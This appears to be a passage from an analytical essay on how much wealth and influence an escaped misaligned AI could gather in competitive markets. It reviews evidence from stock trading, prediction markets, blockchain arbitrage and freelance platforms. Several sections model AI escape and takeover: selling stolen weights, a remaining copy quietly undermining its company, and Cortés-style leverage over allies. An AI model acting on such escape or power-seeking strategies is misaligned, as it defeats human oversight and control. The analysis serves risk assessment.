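Christiano replied that a user's short-term wishes can include a request to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". If the user expects other agents' resources to be more useful, the AI would serve the user better by gathering those resources too. Dai still didn't see how it could do this while remaining under the user's control, and they didn't resolve the matter. Christiano's answer is fairly convincing in a market, because "make me money" is an easy instruction to give and the owner can check the result. It is less convincing if the owner has to understand and approve every trade.

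Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough that people can act as if it were. Most readers who later estimated the probability of that conclusion put it below 50 percent.

### Saving more than everyone else

An agent that earns the same return as everyone else can still gain a larger share of total wealth if it spends less of its income. Suppose everyone earns 5 percent a year, and a misaligned AI reinvests all of it while everyone else spends half. The others' wealth grows at 2.5 percent a year, and the AI's wealth relative to theirs grows tenfold in about 96 years. In a much faster economy, with an ordinary return of 100 percent a year, the same difference in saving would produce that tenfold gain in eight years.

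But this works only as long as all the others keep spending. In Christiano's version, an AI with 1 percent of resources devotes everything to influencing the future, while humans devote a tenth of theirs. The AI ends up with roughly 10 percent of the influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, since the resources humans save can grow as fast as the AI's. Suppose instead that the AI starts with a ten-thousandth of all wealth, and a tenth of the rest belongs to owners who also reinvest everything. The AI can't get much beyond 0.1 percent of the total, however long it waits. The majority could reduce that share further by taxing savers.

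A very small agent can't reinvest all its returns. At 5 percent, $10,000 earns $500 a year, less than half of the $1,200 a year that subscriptions and monitoring cost in the earlier example of free entry. The agent would have to work or find a way to earn a higher return just to keep its capital from shrinking.

### What an escaped copy is worth

These calculations count only money and leave out the value of an escaped AI's weights (its trained parameters). In the hedge-fund example, Xu and Shulman suggest that knowing the fund's strategies might make the employee worth closer to 10 percent of the fund than 0.01 percent. That would cut the fund's lead from 10,000-fold to tenfold and the time needed to catch up by three quarters. If the employee's wealth grows 10 percent a year and the fund's grows 5 percent, catching up takes about 50 years instead of 198. If the employee's wealth relative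 to the fund's doubles every year, it takes little more than three years instead of 13.

The upper end of Xu and Shulman's estimate for the weights, $1.5 trillion, seems to be twice what their assumptions imply. They assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times its $1 trillion training cost, that a second seller would halve the profits, and that the buyer would capture 10 to 50 percent of what remains. That comes to $750 billion at most.

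Ben Pace replied that two sellers may undercut each other until no profit is left. This is Bertrand's result, and it would make the weights almost worthless to the buyer. In Cournot's model, the buyer would earn 44 percent of the monopoly profit, or between $440 billion and $1.3 trillion. Which model is closer to the truth depends largely on computing power. If the two companies can serve everyone who wants the model, the price should fall a lot. If chips are scarce, the price stays high, but the chips' owners may take most of the profit. The buyer may also lose customers who distrust a rogue AI, or face legal action for using stolen weights.

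Even a lower estimate would make an escaped AI far richer than one with $10,000, so Xu and Shulman's point holds if a buyer exists and has no comparable model. But selling the weights would create peers, because the buyer could run as many copies as its processors allowed, all as capable as the original and working in the same markets. The escaped AI would be trading its main advantage for cash, unless the copies shared its aims and secretly helped it.

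### Whether "resources" is the right measure

Kokotajlo raised a similar possibility about the copy that stays behind at Alpha, the company in Xu and Shulman's story. The copy might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine Alpha's plans, and Alpha might be unable to prevent this however much money it spent. Alpha's computers would then count as Alpha's resources while partly serving the escaped AI. That fits Donald Hobson's objection that a weaker party can redirect a richer one's resources. Hobson also rejected the assumption that an agent can add to its resources only slowly, by reinvesting them.

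Kokotajlo's historical evidence is in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. By the final assault on the capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so his force had doubled about every three months. No investment grows that fast, and almost all of the growth came from allies who had their own reasons to fight. Many of them resented Aztec rule. With 168 soldiers, Francisco Pizarro took the Inca emperor hostage and then gave orders through him.

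Other readers objected that smallpox accounted for much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three history books on the subject. Kokotajlo's best counterexample is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without help from plague or civil war, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

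These cases show that a head start in resources can give little protection against a rival that uses other people's resources for its own ends. They do less damage to the competition argument as a whole. Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to somewhat better technology and to strategic and diplomatic skill, which the invaders had gained from earlier campaigns and their opponents lacked. If a misaligned AI has many peers, the people it targets can use equally capable AIs to examine its offers and guard their systems. The AI would then need better luck, less careful victims or a lead in ability.

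### Equal shares among AIs, a smaller share for humans

Strategy-stealing protects humans only if the AIs that hold the other 99 percent act on humans' behalf. Suppose a thousand AI systems hold equal shares of 1 percent of the world's wealth. If each system's wealth grows by 30 percent a year and everyone else's by 3 percent, the AIs will control half of the total in about 20 years. No system would have gained on another, so step 5 of the competition argument would have held throughout.

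*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control of the economy and other social systems in a similar way, without a hostile AI or any sudden advance in ability. Each decision to rely more on AI may make sense to whoever makes it, even as people's combined influence shrinks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Competition among the AIs wouldn't necessarily slow the process. It would make their work cheaper, which would benefit people as customers and give them more reason to hand work over.

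## Have trading edges shrunk as more machines looked for them?

According to the models described so far, an edge shrinks when more traders find it. This can be checked in financial markets, where programs have traded against one another for decades and many of their trades are on record. Evidence from shares, prediction markets and blockchains supports the prediction fairly well for the average trader, but much less well for the best ones.

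### Trading on headlines with GPT-4

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, tested an edge that almost anyone could have copied. They gave GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 American companies and asked whether each was good or bad for the company's short-term share price. They then simulated buying the shares with good news and betting against those with bad news. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024. The version of GPT-4 they used was trained on text that ended in September 2021, so its training text did not include the price movements that followed the headlines.

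Most of a headline's effect on share prices came before an ordinary investor could trade on it. Shares with good overnight news opened 1.27 percent higher on average, and those with bad news opened 1.79 percent lower. But prices kept drifting in the same direction for another day or two. A trader who took positions at the opening price and closed them at the end of the day would have earned an average of 0.34 percent a day before trading costs.

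The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the riskless rate divided by how much its returns vary, was 2.97 over the whole period. That is exceptionally high, but the ratio fell from year to year (see table). The standard errors are rough and treat each day's return as independent.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.1 |
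| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang think the spread of AI probably contributed to the decline. Monthly visits to ChatGPT rose from about 152 million in November 2022 to more than 1.5 billion by the end of 2023. If investors were using such tools to read the news, prices should have reacted to it faster. They call this evidence suggestive and acknowledge that changing market conditions could also explain the decline.

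The timing only partly fits. ChatGPT launched in late November 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The ratio's largest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68, came before either could have made much difference, although some hedge funds were already adopting other generative AI tools in 2022. Nobody outside OpenAI could have used GPT-4 to earn the highest returns in the table, because those returns came before its release. Chance may also explain some of the decline. The fall from the first figure to the last is about twice its standard error, and no two neighbouring figures differ by enough to rule out luck.

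GPT-4 may also have become worse at the task, since its knowledge stopped in September 2021 and the companies and events in the headlines kept changing. *Trading with the Devil* (Zhang, 2025) studies strategies built on a shared forecasting model and suggests that their returns can decline because the model's knowledge goes out of date, its signals spread, or a better model appears. Its backtests show a decline between early 2023 and early 2025, but they don't measure how many traders were using the model, so they can't separate the effect of competition from that of outdated knowledge.

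Trading costs make the decline more important than it looks from the Sharpe ratios alone. The strategy replaced nearly its whole portfolio every day, on both the buying and the selling side. If buying and later selling a share cost 0.1 percent of its value, trading would use up about 0.19 percent a day, more than half of the average return. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that the strategy lost money at a cost of 0.2 percent. If returns varied about as much in 2024 as in the whole period, that year's Sharpe ratio of 1.22 corresponds to a return of roughly 0.14 percent a day, so even a trader who paid only 0.1 percent would have lost money.

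The remaining edge was mostly where large investors could not use it. The drift was several times stronger for small companies than for larger ones, and there was none after bad news for the largest companies. Small companies' shares are expensive to trade in quantity because each order moves the price. An agent with $100 million would therefore have struggled to profit from the drift, though one with $10,000 might still have done so.

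### Later data on headlines

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six small and mid-size AI models manage simulated portfolios of shares in 56 large American companies. The simulations covered 2020, 2022 and January to November 2026. In 91 runs, none of the agents earned a statistically significant excess return. In the median run, 78 percent of the return came from holding the market and common investment styles, which an investor can do cheaply without AI. The agents tended to buy the shares with the most positive news, but two models tested without headlines earned just as much.

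Wang also found that an hour after a headline appeared in 2026, its remaining effect on the price was too small to distinguish from zero. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's earlier sample, shares with good news during the trading day rose 0.19 percentage points more than shares whose news GPT-4 couldn't classify, measured from fifteen minutes after the headline to the end of the day.

The two samples are too different to establish whether the edge had disappeared by 2026. Wang's companies were all large, and Lopez-Lira and Tang had found little drift in large companies. Wang's agents made decisions only once every five trading days, whereas the drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang found ended within about two. Wang also tested a simple rule on the 2026 headlines. It bought shares after a company beat forecasts or raised its outlook and bet against them after a miss or a cut, and it lost an average of 0.067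 percent per trade. But Lopez-Lira and Tang had found no significant drift after earnings reports between 2021 and 2024, so a similar rule might have earned nothing then either.

The same rule appeared to gain 0.32 percent per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date. This was because many of the headlines came out after the market closed, but the simulation let the rule trade on them at that day's closing price. Matching by date often introduces this error. Some of the high returns reported for AI traders may therefore never have existed, in which case their later disappearance is not evidence of competition. Lopez-Lira and Tang avoided the error by trading on evening news only at the next morning's opening price.

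### Smaller profits or faster races

Longer records from before the current AI systems show similar declines. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) collected 97 characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of share returns, and compared the returns of portfolios based on them before and after publication. Returns were 26 percent lower between the end of the original researchers' data and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. The first drop occurred before most traders could have read the papers, so it is a rough upper limit on how much of the original returns came from luck or selective reporting. McLean and Pontiff attribute most of the further drop to investors who learned of the patterns and traded on them.

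That leaves about 40 percent of the original return after publication, so competition among investors did not completely eliminate these patterns. More of the return survived in shares that were expensive or risky to trade, as Lopez-Lira and Tang later found for trading on headlines. A trader with lower costs than others could have kept using some of the patterns for years.

In high-speed arbitrage, by contrast, opportunities became much briefer but hardly less profitable. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) studied a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York, both of which track the same index of large American companies. When the price of one moves, the other should follow, and whoever notices the gap first can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. These gaps typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011.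 But the profit available from each gap hardly changed, and the number of gaps depended mainly on how much the market was moving. Budish and colleagues estimated the total profit available from this pair at about $75 million a year.

More competitors therefore raised the speed needed to profit in this market without reducing the profit available. Firms spent heavily on faster cables, microwave links and computers. Much of the profit may have gone to the suppliers of this equipment, as the theory of free entry would predict, but the fastest firm could still make money. An AI without a fast connection to both exchanges would have earned nothing from these gaps, however well it understood them.

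The two records measure different kinds of edge. Many people can profit from a published pattern at once, though each earns a little less when another joins. Only the first trader to reach a price gap between exchanges profits from it. More competition can therefore halve everyone's return from a published pattern but leave the winner's gross profit from a price gap unchanged.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

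Polymarket is an online prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and a "No" contract pays $1 if it doesn't, so the two together always pay $1. If someone can buy Yes for 55 cents and No for 40 cents, the pair costs 95 cents and makes a 5-cent profit whatever happens. Likewise, in an election with several candidates, one Yes contract on each should cost $1 in total.

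*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) searched for arbitrage trades in 86 million bids on markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that included the American presidential election. It estimates that traders made $39.6 million from them. About $10.6 million came from Yes and No contracts on a single outcome, and about $29 million from combining contracts on several outcomes in the same market.

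Less than $100,000 came from trades across separate markets, such as one on who would win the election and another on the margin of victory. Saguillo and colleagues checked for these trades in only 13 pairs of markets, all about the election. They used a language model to identify logically connected markets, but it was unreliable enough that they had to check its suggestions by hand. Traders may have found these connections difficult to identify too. More capable agents might find many more, but the price gaps in these pairs mostly appeared when there was little money to trade against.

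The $39.6 million total probably includes some profits that were not strictly arbitrage, because Saguillo and colleagues treated purchases by the same account within about an hour as a single trade. Someone who bought Yes, saw its price rise and then bought No to lock in the gain would count as an arbitrageur, although the first purchase was a gamble. But the method would miss a trader who split the two purchases between accounts.

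Profits were unequal, but no single account took most of them. The most successful account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions, about eleven a day, and the top ten together made $8.2 million, or 21 percent of the total. Some of these ten made a few hundred dollars at a time from thousands of transactions, which suggests they were automated. Two others made only about 200 transactions each, with an average profit of more than $2,000 per transaction. One person can control several accounts, so the true concentration may be higher.

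*Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examined offers to buy and sell rather than completed trades, using 75 million snapshots taken during 173 professional basketball games in February and March 2026. It found only seven occasions when a trader could have profited by buying or selling both sides of a single market. With at most $100 invested each time, the seven would have earned $210 in total, most of it from one game in which a late rout led other traders to withdraw their offers.

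Opportunities between markets were more common. A team that wins by at least two points also wins the game, so a contract on that margin should never cost more than a contract on the win. Cheng and colleagues found 290 occasions when a trader could have profited from a violation of this rule, mostly in the last minutes of a game. The typical opportunity returned about 1 percent and lasted 16 seconds. But in 77 percent of cases, a trader could not have invested even $100. Investing up to $100 in every opportunity would have earned $560 in a month, and investing without that limit would have earned about $2,000.

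These numbers are low partly because of how Cheng and colleagues collected the data. They could check each market only once every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so they missed any gap that opened and closed between two checks. The seven single-market gaps had a median measured duration of 3.6 seconds, roughly the shortest they could record, so the true durations may have been much shorter. Cheng and colleagues also ignored offers beyond the best price and opportunities worth less than $10. If fast programs were taking most of the profit within a second, the market would look efficient in this data even though those programs were earning good profits.

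For the same reason, the two studies do not show that arbitrage on Polymarket declined between 2025 and 2026. Saguillo and colleagues counted money that traders had already taken, in a sample that included a presidential election. Cheng and colleagues counted offers that nobody had taken yet, and looked only at basketball. Together, the studies support the narrower conclusion that a newcomer checking prices every few seconds in 2026 would have found very little left in these basketball markets, even though trading in them had grown more than seventeenfold from 2024 to 2025.

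### Bidding for a place in the block

On a blockchain, arbitrageurs often have to bid against one another, which lets researchers see how much of the profit they give up to win. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds. For each block, it randomly picks a computer called a validator to decide which transactions go in and in what order. Programs called searchers look for profitable trades and bid to have them carried out first. Most validators leave assembling blocks to specialists called builders, who collect the searchers' payments and then bid against one another to have the validator choose their block.

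If two searchers find the same $100 trade, they outbid each other for a place in the block until nearly all of the $100 goes to the validator. A searcher that finds the trade alone can offer very little and keep almost everything. *Searcher Competition in Block Building* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result: a searcher can keep at most the amount by which its trades raise the value of the best block the validator can build. For example, if a rival has found a slightly worse way to make the $100 trade that yields only $80, the better searcher can keep at most $20.

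They then model how often searchers find the same trades, giving each of *n* searchers an independent probability *p* of finding any particular opportunity. If *p* is greater than 2 ln(*n*)/*n* and there are fewer opportunities than searchers, the validator almost certainly receives all of the profit when *n* is large. If *p* instead falls in proportion to 1/*n* as searchers join, some opportunities still have only one finder, and that searcher can keep the profit.

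In 2024, about 125 searchers were active on Ethereum, and roughly a third of their bids clashed with others. From these figures, Mamageishvili and colleagues estimate that each searcher found about 1 percent of opportunities. At that rate, half of the opportunities found are found by only one searcher. If each searcher found 5 percent, that share would fall to about 1 percent. An improvement in AI that made every searcher five times better at finding opportunities could therefore eliminate nearly all of their profits, even if no new searchers joined. This calculation assumes that searchers find opportunities independently. In practice, some trades are easier to spot than others, and the obscure ones would probably stay profitable for longer.

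Mamageishvili and colleagues tested the theory with data from September 2023 to February 2024. In these auctions, searchers competed to trade immediately after another user's transaction, which may have moved a price. The median amount that the validator and the user received was about 1 percent higher for each additional bid. This agrees with the theory, but the extra bids may not have caused the increase, because larger opportunities probably attract more bidders. The test also measured the amount paid, whereas the theory is about the share of the profit that the searcher keeps.

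*Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) examines 577,264 successful arbitrage trades made on Ethereum in 2023 through 855 contracts, the small blockchain programs that carry out searchers' trades. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing and ordering the transactions in a block.) The trades brought in $37.8 million, of which the searchers kept $8.9 million, less than a quarter, after fees and bids.

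The contracts that traded most often kept the smallest share of their revenue. Sarenche and Liu identified 88 high-volume contracts, which earned an average of $13 a trade, and 74 that made few trades but earned an average of $375 on each. The most successful high-volume contracts typically kept 18 percent and the least successful about 1 percent. Even the least successful contracts in the other group typically kept 36 percent. One would expect this if many searchers find the common trades and few find the rare ones. However, Sarenche and Liu chose the second group for its high profit per trade, so their sorting explains some of the difference. Their data also leave out failed bids, which use up searchers' time and computing power.

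Profits were very uneven within the high-volume group. Its 11 most successful contracts made about 45 percent of all the profit in the data. The 58 least successful carried out 62 percent of all the trades and made about 7 percent of the profit. A searcher could trade thousands of times a year and still make little more than a dollar on a typical trade.

### Low margins and large profits

The largest searchers compete over price differences between Ethereum's decentralised exchanges (DEXs) and centralised exchanges (CEXs) such as Binance. Prices on Binance change continuously, while prices on Ethereum's exchanges can change only when a new block arrives. If a coin becomes more expensive on Binance, a searcher can buy it on Ethereum at the old price and sell it on Binance a moment later. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) identified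 7.2 million such trades by 19 large searchers between August 2023 and March 2025. They estimate that the trades brought in $233.8 million before payments to builders.

The table gives Wu and colleagues' estimates for the three largest searchers and two smaller ones. Kayle, Shen and Maokai are labels for searchers whose owners the researchers do not name.

| Searcher | Revenue | Paid to builders | Kept | Share kept from a typical trade |
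|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4 million | $47.1 million | $24.3 million | 21% |
| SCP | $71.1 million | $57.4 million | $13.7 million | 19% |
| Kayle | $28.3 million | $16.0 million | $12.3 million | 28% |
| Shen | $18.1 million | $6.3 million | $11.8 million | 53% |
| Maokai | $4.4 million | $1.1 million | $3.3 million | 70% |
| All 19 searchers | $233.8 million | about $144 million | about $90 million | |

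The three leaders took 73 percent of the revenue by trading in huge volume. Wintermute traded $74.8 billion and kept about 3 cents for every $100, which came to $1.65 on a typical trade. Maokai kept 56 cents for every $100 but traded less than a hundredth as much. Many of the smaller searchers specialised in less popular coins, where price gaps were wider but a large order would have moved the price against them. They could therefore earn their higher margins only on small amounts, so an agent that wanted to grow beyond a few million dollars would have had to compete with the leaders.

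Wu and colleagues could see only the Ethereum half of each trade. They estimated the other half from Binance's prices at the moment when each searcher would typically have profited most, and ignored how the searcher's own order would have moved those prices. The profit figures are therefore upper limits for the trades they could identify.

For Wintermute and SCP, though, the low margins understate what the whole businesses earned. Each is affiliated with a builder (rsync for Wintermute, beaverbuild for SCP) and pays it nearly 90 percent of the revenue from trades in that builder's blocks. The builder passes some of that payment on to validators and keeps some. Beaverbuild made an estimated $66.7 million from building blocks over the period, about five times what SCP kept as a searcher, though this includes income from other people's transactions and so isn't all arbitrage profit. SCP's margin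 alone therefore exaggerates how much profit competition removed, because part of the money moved to another branch of the same business.

Trades per day, one measure of competition, rose about sevenfold between the third quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025. But the number of major searchers still active fell from 23 to 11, and by early 2025 the top three were taking around 90 percent of the revenue. Free entry seems to have lowered profits for the smaller searchers, some of which gave up, but it did not bring in enough new ones to threaten the leaders.

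One searcher, Kayle, did break in. It was a minor participant until about June 2024, when it began sending its most valuable trades to Titan, one of the largest builders. Its payments to Titan grew, Titan won more blocks, and within months Kayle was among the top three searchers. Wu and colleagues found that each one's market share tended to rise after the other's, and they think the two had an exclusive arrangement. A newcomer could therefore still succeed, but Kayle's rise seems to have depended at least as much on access to a builder as on finding better trades.

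### What the leaders' profits imply for a newcomer

None of these blockchain studies follows the average searcher's return over many years. The evidence that returns fall over time comes mainly from shares, and the evidence that they are lower where more traders compete comes mainly from blockchains. Both are consistent with competition reducing ordinary traders' profits. But the competition argument also depends on step 5, that no single agent's wealth grows much faster than its peers', and the leaders' returns matter more to that step than the average. Scale and their own builders helped Wintermute and SCP stay on top for the whole 19 months while others left.

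A misaligned AI that entered one of these markets with the same abilities as everyone else would probably have earned what ordinary participants did, a dollar or two on a contested trade and nothing on most others. To match the leaders, it would have needed whatever advantages they had.

Even the leaders' profits are limited, because each market contains only so many mistakes to correct. Suppose one agent had taken all of the profit that the 19 searchers kept, about $57 million a year, and all of the arbitrage profit on Polymarket, another $40 million. If it started with $10,000, earned that $97 million every year and invested the money at 5 percent, it would still need about 37 years to accumulate $10 billion. Share and currency markets are far larger, and an agent that had exhausted the opportunities in one market could move on to another. But to keep doubling its wealth, it would have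 to find ever larger edges in markets where better-funded competitors were already looking for them.

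## What happens to freelance pay when many agents can do the work?

An agent that can't find a profitable trade could sell its work instead. Platforms such as Upwork and Freelancer.com match clients with freelancers who write, translate, design and program, and many of these jobs can be done remotely. If the agent's costs were a small fraction of what a person charges, its wealth could grow very quickly as long as the price of the work stayed near the human rate.

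### A $500 job that costs $5 of computing

Suppose people charge $500 to write a product manual, and an agent can write one with $5 of computing. The agent spends another $20 on having the manual checked, and the platform keeps 10 percent of the price. If the agent bids $490, it receives $441 and makes a $416 profit. Starting with $10,000, it could cover the costs of 400 of these jobs and, with enough clients, end up with about $176,000.

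A second agent with the same costs then bids $450, the first lowers its bid to $400, and the bids keep falling to about $28, or $25 after the platform's fee. At that price, 400 jobs earn back the $10,000 the agent started with but make no profit.

The client gains most, paying $472 less for the manual. The freelancer loses the job. The platform's fee drops from $50 to less than $3, so it would need about 18 times as many jobs to collect the same amount. Whoever supplies the computing still gets $5, or more if agents bid against one another for processors.

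The $5 of computing has little effect on the price at which bidding stops, but failures matter more. If clients reject half of the manuals, the agent spends $50 for each one it gets paid for, and the lowest price it can afford to accept rises to about $56.

Reputation can keep the price above cost. Suppose a bad manual would cost the client $200 in delays. The client thinks an unknown agent has a 20 percent chance of producing one, compared with 2 percent for an agent with a long record. The expected losses are $40 and $4, so the client would pay up to $36 more for the established agent. If both have the original costs, the established agent can charge $64 and make a profit of about $32 per job while unknown rivals break even. This extra profit lasts until enough rivals have built similar records.

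### Freelance platforms since ChatGPT

Most of the evidence is about people, many of whom now use AI tools, rather than agents that bid for themselves. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, 2024) compared Upwork freelancers in writing-related occupations with freelancers whose work ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the writers' monthly jobs fell by about 2 percent and their monthly earnings by about 5 percent relative to the comparison group, and having a strong record did not protect them from these declines.

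In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu (2025) found that postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21 percent compared with postings for jobs that depend on manual skills. Postings for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators appeared. With fewer postings, freelancers faced more competition for each one that remained.

Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that after ChatGPT's launch, the amount of freelance work and freelancers' earnings fell in translation but rose in web development. They explain the difference with a model based on Cournot competition, in which better AI helps freelancers while clients still need them, because they get more done, but hurts them once clients can use the AI instead. Web developers had apparently not reached that point.

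More recent figures for Upwork are worse, at least for small jobs. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on how hard it is to earn side income, reports that Upwork's managers acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. According to the data firm Vollna, postings fell in 11 of 12 major categories in 2025, with writing down 32 percent and translation down 20 percent. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29 percent and the whole market by 19 percent. These counts have no comparison group, so some of the decline may not be due to AI.

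Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while average earnings per contract fell by 13 percent. These figures imply that total spending on these contracts rose by about 65 percent.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) found that clients post fixed-price budgets about 52 percent higher for AI-related projects than for other projects in the same subcategory and month. This is consistent with the 13 percent fall, because AI-related work can pay more than other work while paying less than it did a year ago. The higher budgets may be for harder work, since AI-related projects contain slightly more tasks and combine them in less familiar ways. Budgets also show only what clients say they will spend.

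Chin and colleagues also compared what people use ChatGPT for with what they hire freelancers to do. In 43 of 63 categories, the results fitted simple substitution, meaning that work relatively common on ChatGPT came to make up a smaller share of Upwork postings, or work relatively rare there a larger one. Content writing, for example, lost share and video production gained. The other 20 categories went the opposite way, so ChatGPT use is only a rough guide to which tasks freelancers will lose. All six researchers work for OpenAI or Upwork, which both have an interest in showing that AI leaves freelancers with plenty to do.

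Some of the remaining work is correcting what AI produces. Freelancers interviewed for *From Producing to Validating* (2026) said that clients first try routine work with AI, then hire someone to check and repair the result for less than they used to pay for original work. In the manual example, this is the $20 for checking, which may be most of what people can still earn.

### When every application looks good

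If clients can't tell good workers from bad ones, they have little reason to pay more for good ones. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied how AI affected one way clients told them apart, the short written proposals that applicants submit with their prices for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before chatbots, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort, and applicants who made that effort were more likely to complete the work. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250.

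After AI writing tools spread, employers became much less willing to pay for tailored proposals, and the proposals stopped predicting who would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then used a model fitted to data from before chatbots to estimate what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, and average wages fell by 5 percent. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage when only price mattered. The simulation leaves out AI's other effects on the market.

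A capable AI agent would have serious trouble finding its first clients, because everyone else can write an excellent proposal too. A public record might help, although Galdin and Silbert found that ratings and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the estimated differences in ability.

Clients also seem to give such records less weight than they used to. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) tracked how well the profiles and prices of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers predicted who won contracts from 2021 to early 2026. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* summarizes their main results. Between the period before ChatGPT and the final year of the study, credentials, ratings and self-descriptions became about 10 percent less important in fields highly exposed to AI, relative to unexposed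 fields, while price became about 2 percent more important. Cheaper freelancers won about 8 percent more contracts in the most exposed fields.

Siddiq and Zhang can't fully separate a change in clients' preferences from a change in the jobs they post. The effect is also modest. Three years after chatbots became available, a good profile still had about nine tenths of its earlier predictive importance, so a newcomer without one remained at a considerable disadvantage.

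### Agents bidding against agents

Several marketplaces where AI agents offer to work opened in early 2026, including ClawGig and Clawlancer. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates such a marketplace, called AI-Work. In each of 100 rounds, agents bid for jobs or train to improve their skills. Clients can't see those skills, so the platform ranks bids by price and by a public reputation based on earlier work.

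Eight language models competed alongside two simple fixed strategies. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, won the largest share of the market by bidding low. Its winning bids averaged 55 percent of the client's budget, and it earned $727. GPT-5's winning bids averaged 74 percent, and it earned $703, so undercutting brought in more work but little extra money. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, agents undercut one another, prices stayed lower, and the agents spent less time training. Earnings in the simulation don't subtract the cost of computing, so some of these bids might lose money in practice.

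The platform's ranking formula shows how much a good reputation is worth in the simulation. Leaving aside a random element, a bid's score is proportional to

*q*^0.6 × *x*^(−0.4),

where *q* is the agent's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1 and *x* is its bid as a fraction of the client's budget. An agent with a reputation of 0.9 gets the same score as one with 0.5 if it charges (0.9/0.5)^1.5, or about 2.4, times as much. If the newcomer needs $28 to cover its costs, the established agent can charge $67 and still match it. Chiu and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so real clients may care more or less about reputation.

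Reputation may also be more valuable to an AI than to a person. A freelancer with perfect reviews can do only so many jobs at once, but an agent can run many copies under the same name. In a version of AI-Work with 100 agents acting at random, letting each agent do more jobs at once gave the best-rated agents a larger share. The Gini coefficient (0 means equal shares, 1 means one agent gets everything) was highest, at 0.70, when all the jobs needed the same skill. It fell to 0.24 with 64 skills and a separate reputation for each. An agent that got ahead early in work that all needs the same skill might therefore stay ahead, even with many equally capable peers. This is a more serious problem for step 5 of the competition argument than anything in the studies of human freelancers.

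### Work that few agents can finish

In the manual example, many agents can do the job, but that isn't yet true of much freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real projects from Upwork freelancers, including architectural drawings, animations, audio and web applications. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

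Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, the highest published score so far. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from giving the newer agents more professional software, larger budgets and a second agent that criticised their work before they submitted it.

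*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

These scores suggest that the best agent can complete some projects that no other agent can. Fable 5 must have succeeded where Opus 4.8 failed on at least 7.5 percent of all the projects, which is nearly half of Fable 5's successes. But anyone can pay to use Fable 5, so an escaped copy would still have plenty of competition for those projects.

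The work also costs far more than $5. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If Fable 5 had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, professionals were paid a median of $200 per project and an average of about $630. Many attempts cost less than the limit, and an agent could improve its odds by bidding only for work it is good at. An escaped copy running on rented processors would also avoid paying the developer's markup. Even so, at these success rates, a human freelancer could be cheaper for many projects.

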